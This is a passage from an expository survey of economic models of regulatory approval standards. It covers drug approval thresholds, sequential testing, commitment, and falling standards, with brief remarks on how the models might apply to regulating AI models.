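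Relaxing a strict standard can raise or lower the failure rate among good entrants, depending on how many products are only slightly better than the existing treatment. Hossain and colleagues simulate drugs whose effectiveness varies around a mean, with an existing treatment that helps 50 percent of patients. With a mean of 53 percent, many drugs are only slightly better than that treatment, and relaxing the standard raises the failure rate. With a mean of 62 percent, the rate first rises and then falls, because most good drugs soon enter. With a mean of 67 percent, it falls throughout.

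### How far to trust the drug estimates

Hossain and colleagues estimate the critical p-value for three classes of drug. In each class, they find that 0.05 is about right for a drug with the median revenue. For a cancer drug with about $5 billion in revenue, they put the critical value between 0.1 and 0.2, so a regulator that held such a drug to 0.05 would discourage good drugs without keeping out any bad ones. The drugs most at risk are effective but earn little, such as treatments for rare diseases and low-priced medicines.

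The ratio of cost to value explains most of this. The median fixed cost of a cancer drug is $648 million, which is 13 percent of $5 billion. For heart drugs, the fixed cost is $141 million, or 4 percent of the median revenue of $3.56 billion. The estimates are therefore no more reliable than the cost and revenue figures, which Hossain and colleagues describe as rough. They put the fixed cost of a cancer drug between $150 million and $1 billion, and that range alone moves the critical value for a $5 billion drug from 3 percent to 20 percent.

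A larger problem is which costs to count. The $648 million includes research and development, and a company has already spent much of that by the time it reaches its final trials. If it learns only then that its drug is worthless, it will weigh the chance of a lucky approval against the cost of those trials alone. With the $50 million that Bates and colleagues assume for that cost, the critical value for the same $5 billion drug is 1 percent, and a threshold of 10 or 20 percent would make testing worthless drugs very profitable. The $648 million figure is right only for a company that knows its drug is worthless before it starts spending.

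The comparison with 0.05 also treats approval as a single test. Under the two-trial rule, a worthless drug's overall chance of passing was 0.0625 percent, about 200 times lower than the critical value of 13 percent. If 13 percent were roughly right, the FDA's old default would have been far too strict for such a drug. If the right value were 1 percent, the default would have been only 16 times too strict.

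The most doubtful assumption is that applicants know how good their products are. Drug companies run trials largely because they don't know. A company that wrongly believes in its drug will enter at any threshold it thinks it can profitably meet, and a stricter threshold will then prevent some false approvals. The limit that Bates and colleagues derived allows for such mistakes, but it is 100 percent at the critical p-value, so it guarantees nothing there. A regulator that doubts how much applicants know therefore has a reason to set its threshold below the critical value, although this would lose some good products with small markets.

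Hossain and colleagues consider the objection that, under a lenient threshold, a company would expect to profit from seeking approval for a worthless drug if its potential revenue were, say, $25 billion. They reply that a drug that did nothing would rarely earn so much, because the market and safety monitoring would expose it. This reply is reasonable for drugs that patients and doctors can evaluate after approval, but less convincing where the harm from a bad product comes quickly or is hard to trace.

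### What early and late submissions reveal

In practice, an applicant learns about its product over time, and the regulator learns something from when the applicant submits it. Carpenter and Ting model an applicant that knows more about the product than the regulator does but is still uncertain about it. The applicant can run up to two tests, and everyone sees the results. Before each test, it can instead submit the product or withdraw it.

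Suppose a drug's quality is the share of patients it helps, and each test tries the drug on one patient. Thirty percent of applicants have a stronger drug, whose record so far is equivalent to three successes in ten patients. The others have a weaker drug, with the equivalent of two in ten. Each applicant knows which drug it has, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to approve only drugs with an expected quality of at least 32 percent. One success raises the stronger drug's expected quality to 4/11, or 36 percent, which meets the standard. The weaker drug would need two successes, because one raises its expected quality only to 3/11, or 27 percent.

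An applicant with the stronger drug would like to submit as soon as the first test succeeds. If the regulator approved every early submission, applicants with the weaker drug would do the same, and the average quality of early submissions would be only 31 percent. If it rejected every early submission, it would turn away the stronger drugs. In equilibrium, it approves some and rejects others, so that an applicant with the weaker drug does equally well whether they submit early or test again. About 59 percent of applicants whose weaker drug passed the first test then submit early, and the average quality of early submissions is exactly 32 percent.

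The regulator learns something different from a late submission. Suppose the first test failed and the second succeeded. The stronger drug is now at 33 percent and still deserves approval, while the weaker one is at 25 percent. Most applicants with the weaker drug will have withdrawn after the failure, because even after a success they would need the regulator to approve a drug that didn't deserve it. About one in nine continues. If testing and submitting cost enough, they all withdraw, and the regulator can safely approve every drug that fails its first test and passes its second.

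When tests cost more, the regulator approves a smaller share of early submissions and a larger share of late ones. An applicant with a weaker drug and one success becomes more tempted to submit at once instead of paying for another test, so the regulator has to approve fewer early submissions to discourage it. After a failure, the same applicant becomes more likely to withdraw, so the regulator can approve more late submissions without attracting weak drugs. Suppose submission costs 0.12, on a scale where approval earns the applicant the drug's quality (0.3 for a drug that helps 30 percent of patients). If the cost of a test rises from 0.0005 to 0.0035, approvals of early submissions fall from 65 to 64 percent, while approvals of late submissions, made after a failure and a success, rise from 49 to 56 percent.

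Carpenter and Ting assume that large, experienced companies can test more cheaply. After short testing, the regulator is then more likely to approve a bad product if it comes from a large company, and more likely to reject a good one if it comes from a small company. After long testing, the pattern reverses. A small company that has paid for long, costly testing is more credible, so the regulator approves more of its products, including more bad ones. A large company that submits late gets less credit for its persistence, because its testing was cheap and it could have submitted earlier.

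The same numbers allow a second outcome, in which the regulator would reject any early submission and nobody makes one. About 9 percent of applicants have a stronger drug and one success. They must then run a second test, even though the regulator would approve their drug if it knew what they know. Patients wait longer for those drugs, some of which will not be approved. Carpenter and Ting find that this outcome can arise only if the regulator starts with a low opinion of applicants' products.

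### Company size and mistakes at the FDA

Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about false approvals on drugs the FDA had approved. They could not directly observe which approvals were mistakes, so they looked for later signs of trouble. For 196 drugs approved from 1976 to 1985, they counted the lines a federal audit devoted to serious changes in each drug's label after approval. Half of the drugs had such changes. For 1,071 later drugs, they recorded whether the drug had left the market in at least one other highly developed country (6.1 percent had) and whether it had stayed out of five or more such markets (2.9 percent had). They measured a company's size by the number of drugs it had previously taken into human testing, and the length of testing by the number of months the drug had spent in human testing.

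Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, label changes and foreign withdrawals, both signs of error, became rarer as company size increased, as the model predicts. For drugs with short development times, the model predicts more errors at larger companies, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The link was statistically significant only for label changes, and only in a group of 18 drugs. In the full sample of later drugs, not divided by size or length of testing, company size had no clear relationship with errors.

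The reversal is an unusual prediction, so finding part of it in two data sets supports the model. But the evidence depends on dividing modest samples at cut-offs that Carpenter and Ting chose, so the results could be due to chance. One estimate is also suspiciously large. Among larger companies' slowly developed drugs, a one-standard-deviation increase in company size was associated with a 9-percentage-point drop in foreign withdrawals, which would eliminate nearly all of them.

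The model also predicts that false approvals become more common when submission itself costs more, because a costly submission is more credible and the regulator approves more readily. Carpenter and Ting tested this using a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. They argue that the law cut the overall cost of submission, since faster review was worth far more to companies than the fees. Shorter approval times were associated with fewer signs of error, but the association was significant only for drugs that did not enter foreign markets. Better methods for detecting drug hazards before approval could also explain the association.

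These data can't show how many good products the FDA's standard kept away. Carpenter and Ting's wider database includes 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing and had reliable records. Companies had submitted only 16.7 percent of these for approval and had abandoned the others or left their status unclear. The statistical analysis covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it leaves out every drug whose applicant withdrew.

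## What changes when the applicant can stop testing at any time?

Most of the applicants discussed so far chose a whole trial before seeing any results. But a company can check its results as they arrive and stop when they look bad, and so can an AI developer that runs one evaluation after another. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, evidence arrives continuously, and the applicant can apply for approval or give up at any moment. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, had already studied someone who sways a decision by choosing when to stop collecting public evidence, but in their model the evidence is free. Henry and Ottaviani add a cost of testing, which is why an applicant gives up.

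In this model, the applicant knows no more about its product than the regulator does, so the deterrence described in the last section does not occur.

### Where the applicant gives up

The regulator chooses the approval standard *S*, and the applicant chooses the quitting belief *s*. The applicant keeps testing while the belief that its product is good stays between the two. When delay costs nothing, the applicant's choice of *s* follows from the chance of approval and the expected amount of testing.

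The chance of approval depends only on the two limits and the starting belief *q*. Nobody can predict whether new evidence will raise or lower a correct belief, so the average final belief must equal *q*. If *P* is the chance of reaching *S*, then *q* = *PS* + (1 − *P*)*s*, and therefore

*P* = (*q* − *s*)/(*S* − *s*)

The expected amount of testing is easiest to find from the log-odds of the belief, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), because each new piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from them. They drift upward if the product is good and downward at the same speed if it is bad. One unit of testing is the amount that moves them by 1 in the right direction on average, for instance from a belief of 0.5 to one of 0.73 for a good product. If the test signal has a drift of *μ* for a good product and −*μ* for a bad one, with noise *σ*, one unit takes *σ*²/2*μ*² of time. For a drug whose effect would be a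 fifth of a standard deviation if it worked and zero if it didn't, one unit is 50 patients.

Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, prove that the expected amount of testing depends only on where the belief starts and where it may end:

expected testing = *P* × *g*(*S*) + (1 − *P*) × *g*(*s*) − *g*(*q*), where *g*(*q*) = (2*q* − 1) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

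Each unit of testing raises the function *g* by 1 on average, whatever the current belief, so the total expected rise in *g* equals the expected amount of testing. Because *g* is lowest at a belief of 0.5 and grows without limit as the belief approaches 0 or 1, reaching certainty would take endless testing.

If approval is worth *v* and a unit of testing costs *k*, the applicant's expected profit is *vP* minus *k* times the expected testing. A lower quitting belief improves the chance of approval but requires more testing. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to *s* to zero gives

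*g*(*S*) − *g*(*s*) − *g*′(*s*)(*S* − *s*) = *v*/*k*

where *g*′(*s*) = 2 ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + (2*s* − 1)/(*s*(1 − *s*)). The starting belief *q* has dropped out. An applicant whose product once looked excellent and one whose product always looked doubtful give up at the same point, however much either has spent. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this also holds when delay is costly.

The left side of the equation rises with *S* and falls as *s* rises, so when the regulator raises *S*, *s* must rise too to keep the two sides equal. An applicant near its quitting belief weighs a small chance of approval against the cost of more tests. A higher standard reduces that chance and requires more tests, so the applicant quits when its product looks somewhat better than it would have at the old quitting point.

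The table assumes that approval is worth ten units of testing (*v*/*k* = 10). It compares a promising product (initial belief 0.6) with an unpromising one (initial belief 0.2).

| Approval standard | Quitting belief | Promising: expected testing | Promising: chance of approval | Promising: good products missed | Unpromising: expected testing | Unpromising: chance of approval | Unpromising: good products missed |
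|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 84% | 2% | 1.03 | 21% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.64 | 62% | 7% | 0.85 | 12% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 2.79 | 53% | 13% | 0.37 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.999 | 0.25 | 3.44 | 47% | 22% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

A stricter standard leads to more testing of the promising product and less of the unpromising one. Belief in the promising product starts far above the level at which the applicant quits, so the main effect is that the applicant needs more evidence to win approval. In the drug example, the expected trial for this product grows from 28 patients to 172. Belief in the unpromising product starts only slightly above the quitting level, which rises with the standard. Before the standard reaches 0.999, the quitting level passes the starting belief, and the applicant doesn't test the product at all.

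A high enough standard also reduces testing of promising products. At a standard of 0.9999, expected testing falls back to 2.92 units, and at about 0.99998 the applicant doesn't start. If unpromising products are common, total testing can fall at a much lower standard. Raising the standard from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 1.15 units for each promising product and removes 0.48 for each unpromising one, so the total falls if there are more than about 2.4 unpromising products for every promising one.

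Applicants with much more to gain hardly react to a stricter standard. If approval is worth 100 units of testing instead of ten, raising the standard from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the quitting belief only from 0.009 to 0.011. As testing becomes free, the quitting belief goes to zero and the chance of approval approaches *q*/*S*, which is what an applicant could achieve in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model by designing any test it liked. An applicant with free evidence therefore doesn't need to control the test's design, as long as it can decide when to stop.

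### Do people stop when the theory predicts?

Henry and Ottaviani cite a laboratory experiment to support the claim that people collect less evidence when success becomes harder to reach. In Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey's *Information gatekeepers* (2012), two opponents could each pay for public evidence about an unknown fact, hoping to sway a decision-maker their way. In theory, when evidence becomes more expensive for one opponent, that person should buy less and the other should buy more. A determined opponent works like a strict standard because both make a favorable result less likely to settle the matter.

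The subjects responded to both costs as predicted, and only 15 percent of their choices were mistakes. They bought evidence in 39 percent of the cases where they should have stopped, but stopped in only 8 percent of the cases where they should have continued. They learned little over 40 rounds.

If companies behaved like these subjects, they would give up later than the formula predicts, and strict standards would lead them to abandon fewer good products. But a company has more at stake than a laboratory subject and can hire statisticians to tell it when to stop. The experiment also had no regulator and no announced standard, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

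### Three ways to organize approval

The discussion so far has taken the standard as given. Henry and Ottaviani also work out which standard results from each of the three games they see in the FDA's history. In the applicant-led game, the applicant makes a single request; under no commitment, the regulator can always ask for more evidence; and under commitment, the regulator fixes its standard in advance.

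Under the applicant-led arrangement, the applicant stops as soon as the belief reaches the regulator's break-even point, where approval is worth nothing to the regulator on average. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, see the same danger in adaptive trials, whose designs can change as results come in. The FDA has encouraged these trials since 2004. A company free to choose any design would stop once the estimated effect was barely positive, and the public could then gain less than it does from conventional trials.

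A regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance holds out for more than its break-even belief, but it limits how much it demands because waiting delays a good product and an applicant that meets a setback may quit. The more easily the applicant gives up, the less the regulator gains by asking for more evidence, so it settles for a lower standard. The outcome is an approval standard and a quitting point that neither side wants to change, given the other's choice.

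An invented example shows how much results can differ between the arrangements. Approval is worth $100 million to the applicant, a unit of testing costs $10 million, and each unit delays approval enough to reduce its value to both sides by about a tenth. The public gains $200 million from a good product and loses $800 million from a bad one, so a regulator that counts only the public's gains and losses breaks even when it believes a product has an 80% chance of being good. Thirty of 100 products are good. The last row of the table describes a planner who pays for the tests, makes all the decisions and counts both sides' gains. Payoffs are in millions of dollars per product.

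| Arrangement | Approval standard | Quitting belief | Good products approved (of 30) | Bad products approved (of 70) | Applicant's payoff | Public's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-led | 0.80 | 0.09 | 23 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| No commitment | 0.98 | 0.19 | 14 | fewer than 1 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Commitment | 0.95 | 0.15 | 18 | 1 | 5 | 22 | 26 |
| Planner | 0.95 | 0.06 | 26 | 1 | | | 32 |

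### Why commitment makes the regulator more lenient

In this model, the regulator uses commitment to be more lenient, whereas the committees and employers discussed earlier used it to be tougher. Without commitment, the regulator in the example ends up with a standard of 0.98. That is its best standard if it takes the applicant's quitting belief of 0.19 as given, so lowering it slightly would reduce the public's payoff very little. If the regulator lowered the standard to 0.96 and the applicant's quitting belief stayed the same, the public's payoff would fall from $18.1 million to $17.6 million.

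But the applicant does respond to an announced standard. It expects an easier path to approval, so it now keeps testing until its belief falls to 0.16. Some good products that it would have abandoned go on to win approval, and the public's payoff rises to $21.2 million. The regulator always benefits from longer testing because it pays nothing for the evidence. It keeps relaxing the standard until the harm from approving products on weaker evidence outweighs the gain from longer testing, at about 0.95.

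Both sides therefore do at least as well with commitment as without it. The regulator could always have announced 0.98, so being able to commit can't hurt it, and the applicant faces a lower standard. Some projects start only because of the commitment. In the example, an applicant whose product starts at a belief of 0.15 would begin testing if the regulator promised a low enough standard, but not if the regulator could keep asking for more.

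The promise is hard to keep because, when the belief reaches 0.95, the regulator would prefer to wait for 0.98. By then the applicant has already done the testing that the lower standard was meant to encourage. The best standard to announce also depends on the initial belief. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the regulator would announce about 0.97. The applicant would be less likely to get close to quitting, so it would need less encouragement. It would also be more likely to reach the standard, so a standard that accepts weak evidence would do more harm. Henry and Ottaviani assume that the regulator announces one standard and doesn't change it. A later section considers standards that fall when results are bad.

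The regulator would have to know what approval is worth to the applicant and what testing costs to find the best standard. Adusumilli and Vemulapati object that applicants have reason to misstate both, and that the law often requires the same rule for everyone. They propose that the regulator accept any trial design whose expected benefit to the public exceeds a fixed minimum, and let the applicant choose among those designs. In their simulations, based on past clinical trials, this reduced the expected number of patients by more than 48 percent compared with conventional trials of equal benefit to the public.

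In the invented example, any standard between 0.93 and 0.96 gives the public at least 97 percent of the best possible payoff, so a regulator may not need to know much to get most of the gain. In the static model with a fixed testing cost, setting the standard slightly too high did much more harm, because testing stopped abruptly just above the best standard. Here the applicant would still begin testing at any standard up to about 0.997, although it would give up after smaller setbacks as the standard rose.

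The no-commitment result assumes that when the regulator asks for more evidence, the applicant must either continue testing or abandon the project for good. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020) point out in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* that many outcomes would be possible if the applicant could pause without abandoning the project. Pausing works if both sides expect the regulator to give in, but if they expect it to hold out, the applicant gains nothing by pausing and resumes testing. Companies do put projects on hold, so 0.98 is closer to the highest standard that a regulator without commitment could obtain than to a firm prediction.

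Che and colleagues also note that the applicant-led arrangement would fail if the regulator could decide without waiting for the applicant's request and was worse off the longer it waited. The regulator gains nothing on average from the evidence it will receive, so it would decide at once, before the applicant could test.

### Which arrangement is best for society?

Henry and Ottaviani judge the three arrangements by the sum of both sides' payoffs minus the cost of testing. They prove that whenever testing costs anything, all three lead to too many missed approvals. In the example, the planner continues testing until the belief falls to 0.06, while the applicants quit at 0.09, 0.15 or 0.19. An applicant quits when it expects no further profit, and it ignores the gain that the public would still get from a later approval under commitment or no commitment.

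Under the applicant-led arrangement, approval at a standard of 0.8 is worth nothing to the public on average, so the applicant ignores no public gain when it quits, and it quits where the planner would want it to. But the planner would set the standard at 0.95 instead. A decision is worth more at that standard, so the planner would find it worthwhile to test for longer. Missed approvals are still too common, though less so than under the other arrangements.

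If testing were free and delay had no cost, the planner would learn the truth about every product, and the applicant-led arrangement would clearly be the worst, because applicants would stop far too early on good news. As testing becomes more expensive, the planner accepts weaker evidence. It will even approve below the regulator's break-even belief, because it also counts the applicant's gain from approval. If testing is expensive enough, the approval standard is too strict under every arrangement and testing of unpromising products ends too early. The applicant-led arrangement is then closest to what the planner would do, so Henry and Ottaviani conclude that it is best for society. High costs of delay and large profits from approval also favor it. They argue that a committed regulator that could relax its standard after bad results would still do worse when testing is expensive, because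 it would never approve below its break-even belief.

The ranking depends on the size of the public's stakes. Suppose the public in the example gains only $50 million from a good product and loses only $200 million from a bad one. The regulator's break-even belief is still 0.8, so the applicant and the regulator behave as before. But the applicant's profit now makes up more of the total. That total is $14 million per product under the applicant-led arrangement, $10 million under commitment and less than $7 million without commitment. A planner would approve at 0.78 and quit at 0.09, which is almost exactly what happens under the applicant-led arrangement. If the harm from a bad product stays four times as large as the gain from a good one, that arrangement produces the highest total as long as the gain is below about $90 million.

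This conclusion treats a dollar of company profit as equal to a dollar of benefit to patients. Someone who gives profits less weight would favor the applicant-led arrangement in fewer cases, and someone who gives them no weight would never favor it, since the public gains nothing from it on average. The conclusion also assumes that the regulator can't be misled about the evidence. Henry and Ottaviani show that the outcome is the same if the applicant observes the results privately, but only if it can prove what it found and the regulator can see how long it tested.

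Prices affect the comparison because they shift part of the gain from patients to the company. If patients pay more, the company tests for longer, and patients' representatives demand stronger evidence before approving. Above a certain price, society does best under the applicant-led arrangement. When the price is set matters even more. If the company could set it when applying for approval, it could charge patients everything the product was expected to be worth to them. It would then test exactly as much as the planner would, under any arrangement. If the buyers set the price at that point, they would pay as little as possible, and a company that foresaw this would run no tests.

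### When strictness prevents wasteful testing

The case for leniency assumes that the regulator ignores the cost of testing. A regulator that acts as a social planner counts that cost and may want some applicants to test less. A company cares about the price it will receive, but for society that price is only a transfer from patients to the company. If the price is high, the company may keep testing a product even when its prospects no longer justify the cost to society.

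Suppose patients gain $100 million from a good drug, suffer $300 million of harm from a bad one and pay $100 million for either. A unit of testing costs $10 million, delay costs nothing and the approval standard is 0.9. Each approval is then worth $100 million to the company but $60 million to society, since one approved drug in ten is bad. Suppose also that 100 drugs each have a 13 percent chance of being good, just above the roughly 11 percent at which companies quit. Their companies spend $267 million on tests and win about three approvals, worth $293 million to them. Those approvals are worth only $176 million to society, $91 million less than the tests cost. If the regulator commits to a standard of 0.96, the companies don't start testing, and society avoids that loss.

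Henry and Ottaviani prove that when the price is fairly high, such a regulator should commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply, and that the standard should be stricter for less promising products. If a product is unpromising enough, the regulator should set a standard that prevents testing at any price. When the price is low, companies with reasonable products test too little, so the regulator should be lenient, as before.

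A planner that can't commit can also leave approval to a body that considers only patients' interests, such as the medical association that vetted American drugs before the government had the power to do so. If the planner kept the decision, the company would test a doubtful product until the planner was just willing to approve it. Approval would then be worth nothing to society, and the tests would have been wasted. A body that ignores company profits must be more confident that a product is good before approving it, so companies with the weakest products don't start testing, and those that do test produce useful evidence.

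The FDA already blocks some testing directly. Henry and Ottaviani cite figures showing that the agency put 8.9 percent of the 2013 applications to begin human trials on hold, and later allowed about half of those to proceed. They interpret a hold as an extreme case of a strict commitment. A patient who enrolls in a trial of an unpromising drug is not available for a better one, and a company that counts only its own costs has no reason to consider that. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that this problem could be common with immunotherapies, treatments that use the immune system against cancer, because in 2017 companies were running about 1,000 trials of them and struggling to find enough patients.

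## Should a regulator lower its standard to keep a discouraged applicant testing?

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator announces one standard and keeps to it. If results disappoint, the applicant eventually quits, and the regulator loses a source of free evidence. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, asks whether the regulator could do better with a standard that depends on the results so far. The setting is otherwise similar, and the regulator can commit to its rule but can't pay the applicant. McClellan proves that when the applicant is about to quit, the regulator should lower its standard just enough to keep the applicant testing.

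### A single concession

In the invented example from the last section, the regulator breaks even at a belief of 0.8. For products that start at 0.3, the best fixed standard is 0.95, and the applicant quits if the belief falls to 0.15.

Suppose the believed probability that the product is good has fallen to 0.15. If the regulator insists on 0.95, the applicant quits and the public gets nothing. If the regulator lowers the standard to 0.88, the applicant keeps testing until the probability either reaches 0.88 or falls to about 0.12. About four of every 100 such products win approval, and 88 percent of those are good. The public gains $2.9 million per product on average, and the applicant gains about $0.5 million.

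The regulator loses nothing by making this concession, because it would otherwise have approved none of these products. Products that have not fallen to 0.15 must still reach the old standard of 0.95. The public's expected payoff per product, measured from the start of testing, rises from $22 million to $24 million. McClellan uses this kind of two-step comparison to show why a fixed standard is not the best rule.

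### The best rule

After one cut, the applicant is again about to quit when the belief falls to 0.12. McClellan's best rule replaces the single cut with a continuous series of tiny ones. The standard stays fixed until the belief falls to the point where the applicant would quit. The regulator then cuts it each time the belief reaches a new low, by just enough to keep the applicant testing, and never raises it again. When the belief reaches a floor, further cuts would hurt the regulator more than the extra testing would help, so it lets the applicant quit.

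In the example, the rule works out as follows.

| Lowest belief so far | Approval standard |
|---|---|
| 0.19 or higher | 0.98 |
| 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 0.09 (the floor) | 0.80, and the regulator ends the process |

Suppose the standard starts at 0.98 and early results lower the belief from 0.30 to 0.15. The standard begins to fall when the belief drops below 0.19, and it reaches 0.95 when the belief reaches 0.15. Better results then raise the belief to 0.60, but the standard stays at 0.95. Bad results lower the belief to 0.16, which is not a new low, so the standard still doesn't change. More bad results lower the belief to 0.13, and the standard falls to 0.91. If the belief then rises to 0.91, the regulator approves the product.

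Another applicant might also reach 0.60 without ever having fallen below 0.25, and it would still have to reach 0.98. Two products that are equally likely to be good can therefore face different standards, with the lower standard applied to the product with the worse history.

This happens because the regulator needs to track only two things, the current belief and its lowest point so far. The lowest point measures how much the regulator has had to concede. The regulator can't withdraw the concession when results improve, because the applicant kept testing at the low point only in the hope of approval at the reduced standard. A large cut now and an increase later could also have encouraged the applicant. But a small cut does the regulator little harm and each further cut does more, so it does best to spread its concessions evenly, keeping the standard constant for as long as the applicant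 will stay.

This rule raises the public's payoff in the example to about $27 million per product, from $22 million under the best fixed standard. The regulator approves 23 of the 30 good products instead of 18, and still only about one of the 70 bad ones. The applicant's expected profit falls from $5 million to $2 million. Under a fixed standard, the regulator had to encourage every applicant in advance by asking for only 0.95. With this rule, it can start at 0.98, the standard it would apply without commitment, and lower it only for applicants that would otherwise leave.

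Unlike the best fixed standard, the best flexible rule also doesn't depend on the starting belief, as McClellan proves.

### Why slow approvals are more often mistaken

Five percent of approved products are bad under a fixed standard of 0.95, however long the testing took. Under the falling standard, the error rate depends on whether the regulator approved the product before or after a cut. In the example, the regulator approves about 24 of every 100 products. It approves about 14 of them before any cut, and 2 percent of those are bad. It approves the other ten after a cut, usually after longer testing, and 8 percent of those are bad.

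Under this rule, slow approvals still benefit the public on average, because the standard never falls below the break-even belief. A regulator that finds more mistakes among them therefore need not have been careless. The pattern would not prove that the regulator was following the rule, either. McClellan notes that a similar relationship can arise when one person both tests and decides, if quality can take many values instead of just good or bad.

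### A fast track for applicants with strong early results

So far we have assumed that the applicant knows no more than the regulator. McClellan also considers applicants who have private early results, for instance from animal studies, that are either strong or weak. The regulator would like to ask for less public evidence when the early results are strong, but then every applicant would claim to have strong results.

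McClellan's solution gives applicants a choice of two tracks. The ordinary track works much as before. The fast track starts with a lower standard but has a removal point. If the public results fall to that point, the product can still be approved, but the regulator raises the standard so sharply that an applicant with weak early results would quit at once. If results get worse still, the standard gradually falls again. Eventually the regulator applies the rule it would have used if it had known from the start that the early results were strong.

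Suppose strong early results put the chance that a product is good at 0.80, and weak ones put it at 0.30. On the fast track, an honest applicant with strong results is approved if that chance rises to 0.98 and removed if it falls to 0.70. The same public results would move the belief of an applicant that lies about having strong results from 0.30 to either 0.84 or 0.20. The honest applicant has a 64 percent chance of removal, compared with 84 percent for the liar. Removal also hurts the liar more, because an applicant at 0.70 may still find a stricter standard worth meeting, while one at 0.20 gives up. The regulator can therefore make lying less attractive without paying anyone to tell the truth.

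The threat of removal doesn't always stop a weak applicant from lying. With the same payoffs and testing costs as in the earlier example, lying would be worth about $9 million to the weak applicant, and telling the truth only $2 million. The regulator would have to remove applicants sooner, start the fast track at a higher standard or make the ordinary track more generous. In McClellan's model, the regulator may make the ordinary track so generous that it approves some products below its break-even belief.

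A fast track is not always the best design either. For some values of the model's parameters, applicants with strong early results should have to produce more public evidence than the others throughout. McClellan's *Supplement to "Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms"* (2022) proves that applicants with strong early results should start with a standard at least as low as the others' if even products with weak early results begin above the break-even belief.

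Private information also changes who should pay for testing. If the regulator and the applicant have the same information, more expensive tests always hurt the regulator because they make it harder to keep the applicant testing. But the regulator can gain from expensive tests when the applicant knows more, because they discourage applicants with weak products from pretending to have strong ones. McClellan offers this as a reason to make drug companies pay for their own trials.

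### Does the falling standard reward bad news?

In the model, lowering the standard after bad results doesn't give applicants a reason to want bad results, because the regulator lowers it only enough to keep the applicant from quitting. The applicant in the example expects a profit of $2 million at the start, but no profit whenever its results reach a new low.

The rule is more vulnerable to bad results that the applicant doesn't believe. Suppose a company runs a careless trial that lowers the regulator's belief from 0.30 to 0.13 but leaves the company's own belief at 0.30. Before the trial, the company needed results roughly 110 times as likely from a good product as from a bad one. After the regulator lowers the standard to 0.91, results roughly 70 times as likely are enough. The company may not gain from this, because it has spent money on the trial and is closer to the floor. Still, a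 regulator should check that a failed trial was a fair test before lowering the standard.

Hiding bad results is a more obvious temptation. An applicant that reveals a new low in the evidence expects no further profit, so it has nothing to lose by concealing the result. McClellan assumes that the regulator can make applicants register their experiments in advance and can verify the outcomes. This is reasonable for clinical trials, but not for the animal studies that come before them. If an applicant could run ten tests and report only the best three, the regulator would be too confident in the product and, under either a fixed or a falling standard, would approve more bad products than it intended. It also wouldn't know how low the evidence had fallen. A regulator of AI models would need a reliable record of every relevant test before it could use this rule.

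As with a fixed standard, the regulator must also know the applicant's costs, because an applicant that could exaggerate them would get larger cuts to the standard than it needed. In *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) study a regulator that doesn't know the cost of a drug's final trial. The regulator can commit to a final standard lower than the one it would choose after seeing the results. It makes a single offer, which the company accepts if its costs are low enough. Unlike McClellan's regulator in the case without private information, it may promise to approve some drugs that turn out to do slightly more harm than good, because otherwise no company would run the trial.

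For one drug with poor prospects, Xu and colleagues estimate that this leniency raises the regulator's payoff from $187 million to $231 million. Letting the company sell the drug while it runs the final trial raises the payoff to $270 million, and adding leniency brings no further gain. Leniency matters more for drugs with even poorer prospects. These estimates suggest that allowing sales during the final trial is often a better way to keep a company testing than lowering the standard.

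A regulator could also keep its standard and subsidize testing. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that the regulator refund a share of the testing costs if the product wins approval. The paper's statistical test caps the chance of approving an inadequate product, however many times the applicant checks its results. In simulations based on antibiotic data, the scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35 percent compared with conventional trials that don't proceed in stages. Some of that gain may therefore come from testing in stages and not from the subsidy.

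### Is the promise credible?

Suppose the regulator lowered its standard to 0.95 after bad results, and the belief has since recovered to 0.95. The regulator would now prefer to wait for more evidence before approving, as it would with a fixed standard.

McClellan shows that a regulator may keep its promise even when it is free to break it. In this model, the applicant can pause testing and resume later. The applicant stops when the belief reaches the promised standard of 0.95. The regulator then approves, because it expects no more evidence and approval at that belief is worthwhile. If the applicant pauses earlier, the regulator waits because it expects testing to resume. Neither side gains by deviating, and the outcome is the same as under commitment.

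This shows only that the promise can be credible. The promise depends on each side having the right expectations of the other, and Che and colleagues showed that pausing makes many other outcomes possible. If an applicant that stops can never resume, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model, there is an equilibrium in which the standard stays fixed. McClellan also suggests that an agency like the FDA would keep its promises because it deals with many drugs and has a reputation to protect. The fast track does need commitment, because after removing an applicant from it, the regulator would prefer a lower standard than the one it threatened to impose.

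### How well does the theory fit drug approval?

McClellan argues that the rule explains why drug companies often run further trials after a failure and win approval if those succeed. Suppose a trial succeeds only if its results are 110 times as likely from a good drug as from a bad one. A successful first trial raises the belief that the drug is good from 0.30 to 0.98. If the first trial fails and the belief drops to 0.15, a successful second trial raises it only to 0.95. A regulator that applies the same test to each trial therefore approves the drug at a lower belief after a failure, so it has lowered its standard without changing its written requirements. The same thing would happen if the regulator gave failed trials too little weight, so the practice is weak evidence that the FDA is deliberately encouraging companies to continue.

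McClellan's other example of a falling standard is Alzheimer's disease. After many drugs had failed, the FDA proposed in February 2018 to drop one of the criteria for a successful trial in the early stages of the disease. News reports said the change would encourage companies to run trials. McClellan acknowledges that the model follows one drug, whereas these failures involved many, but argues that the failures discouraged later companies in the same way.

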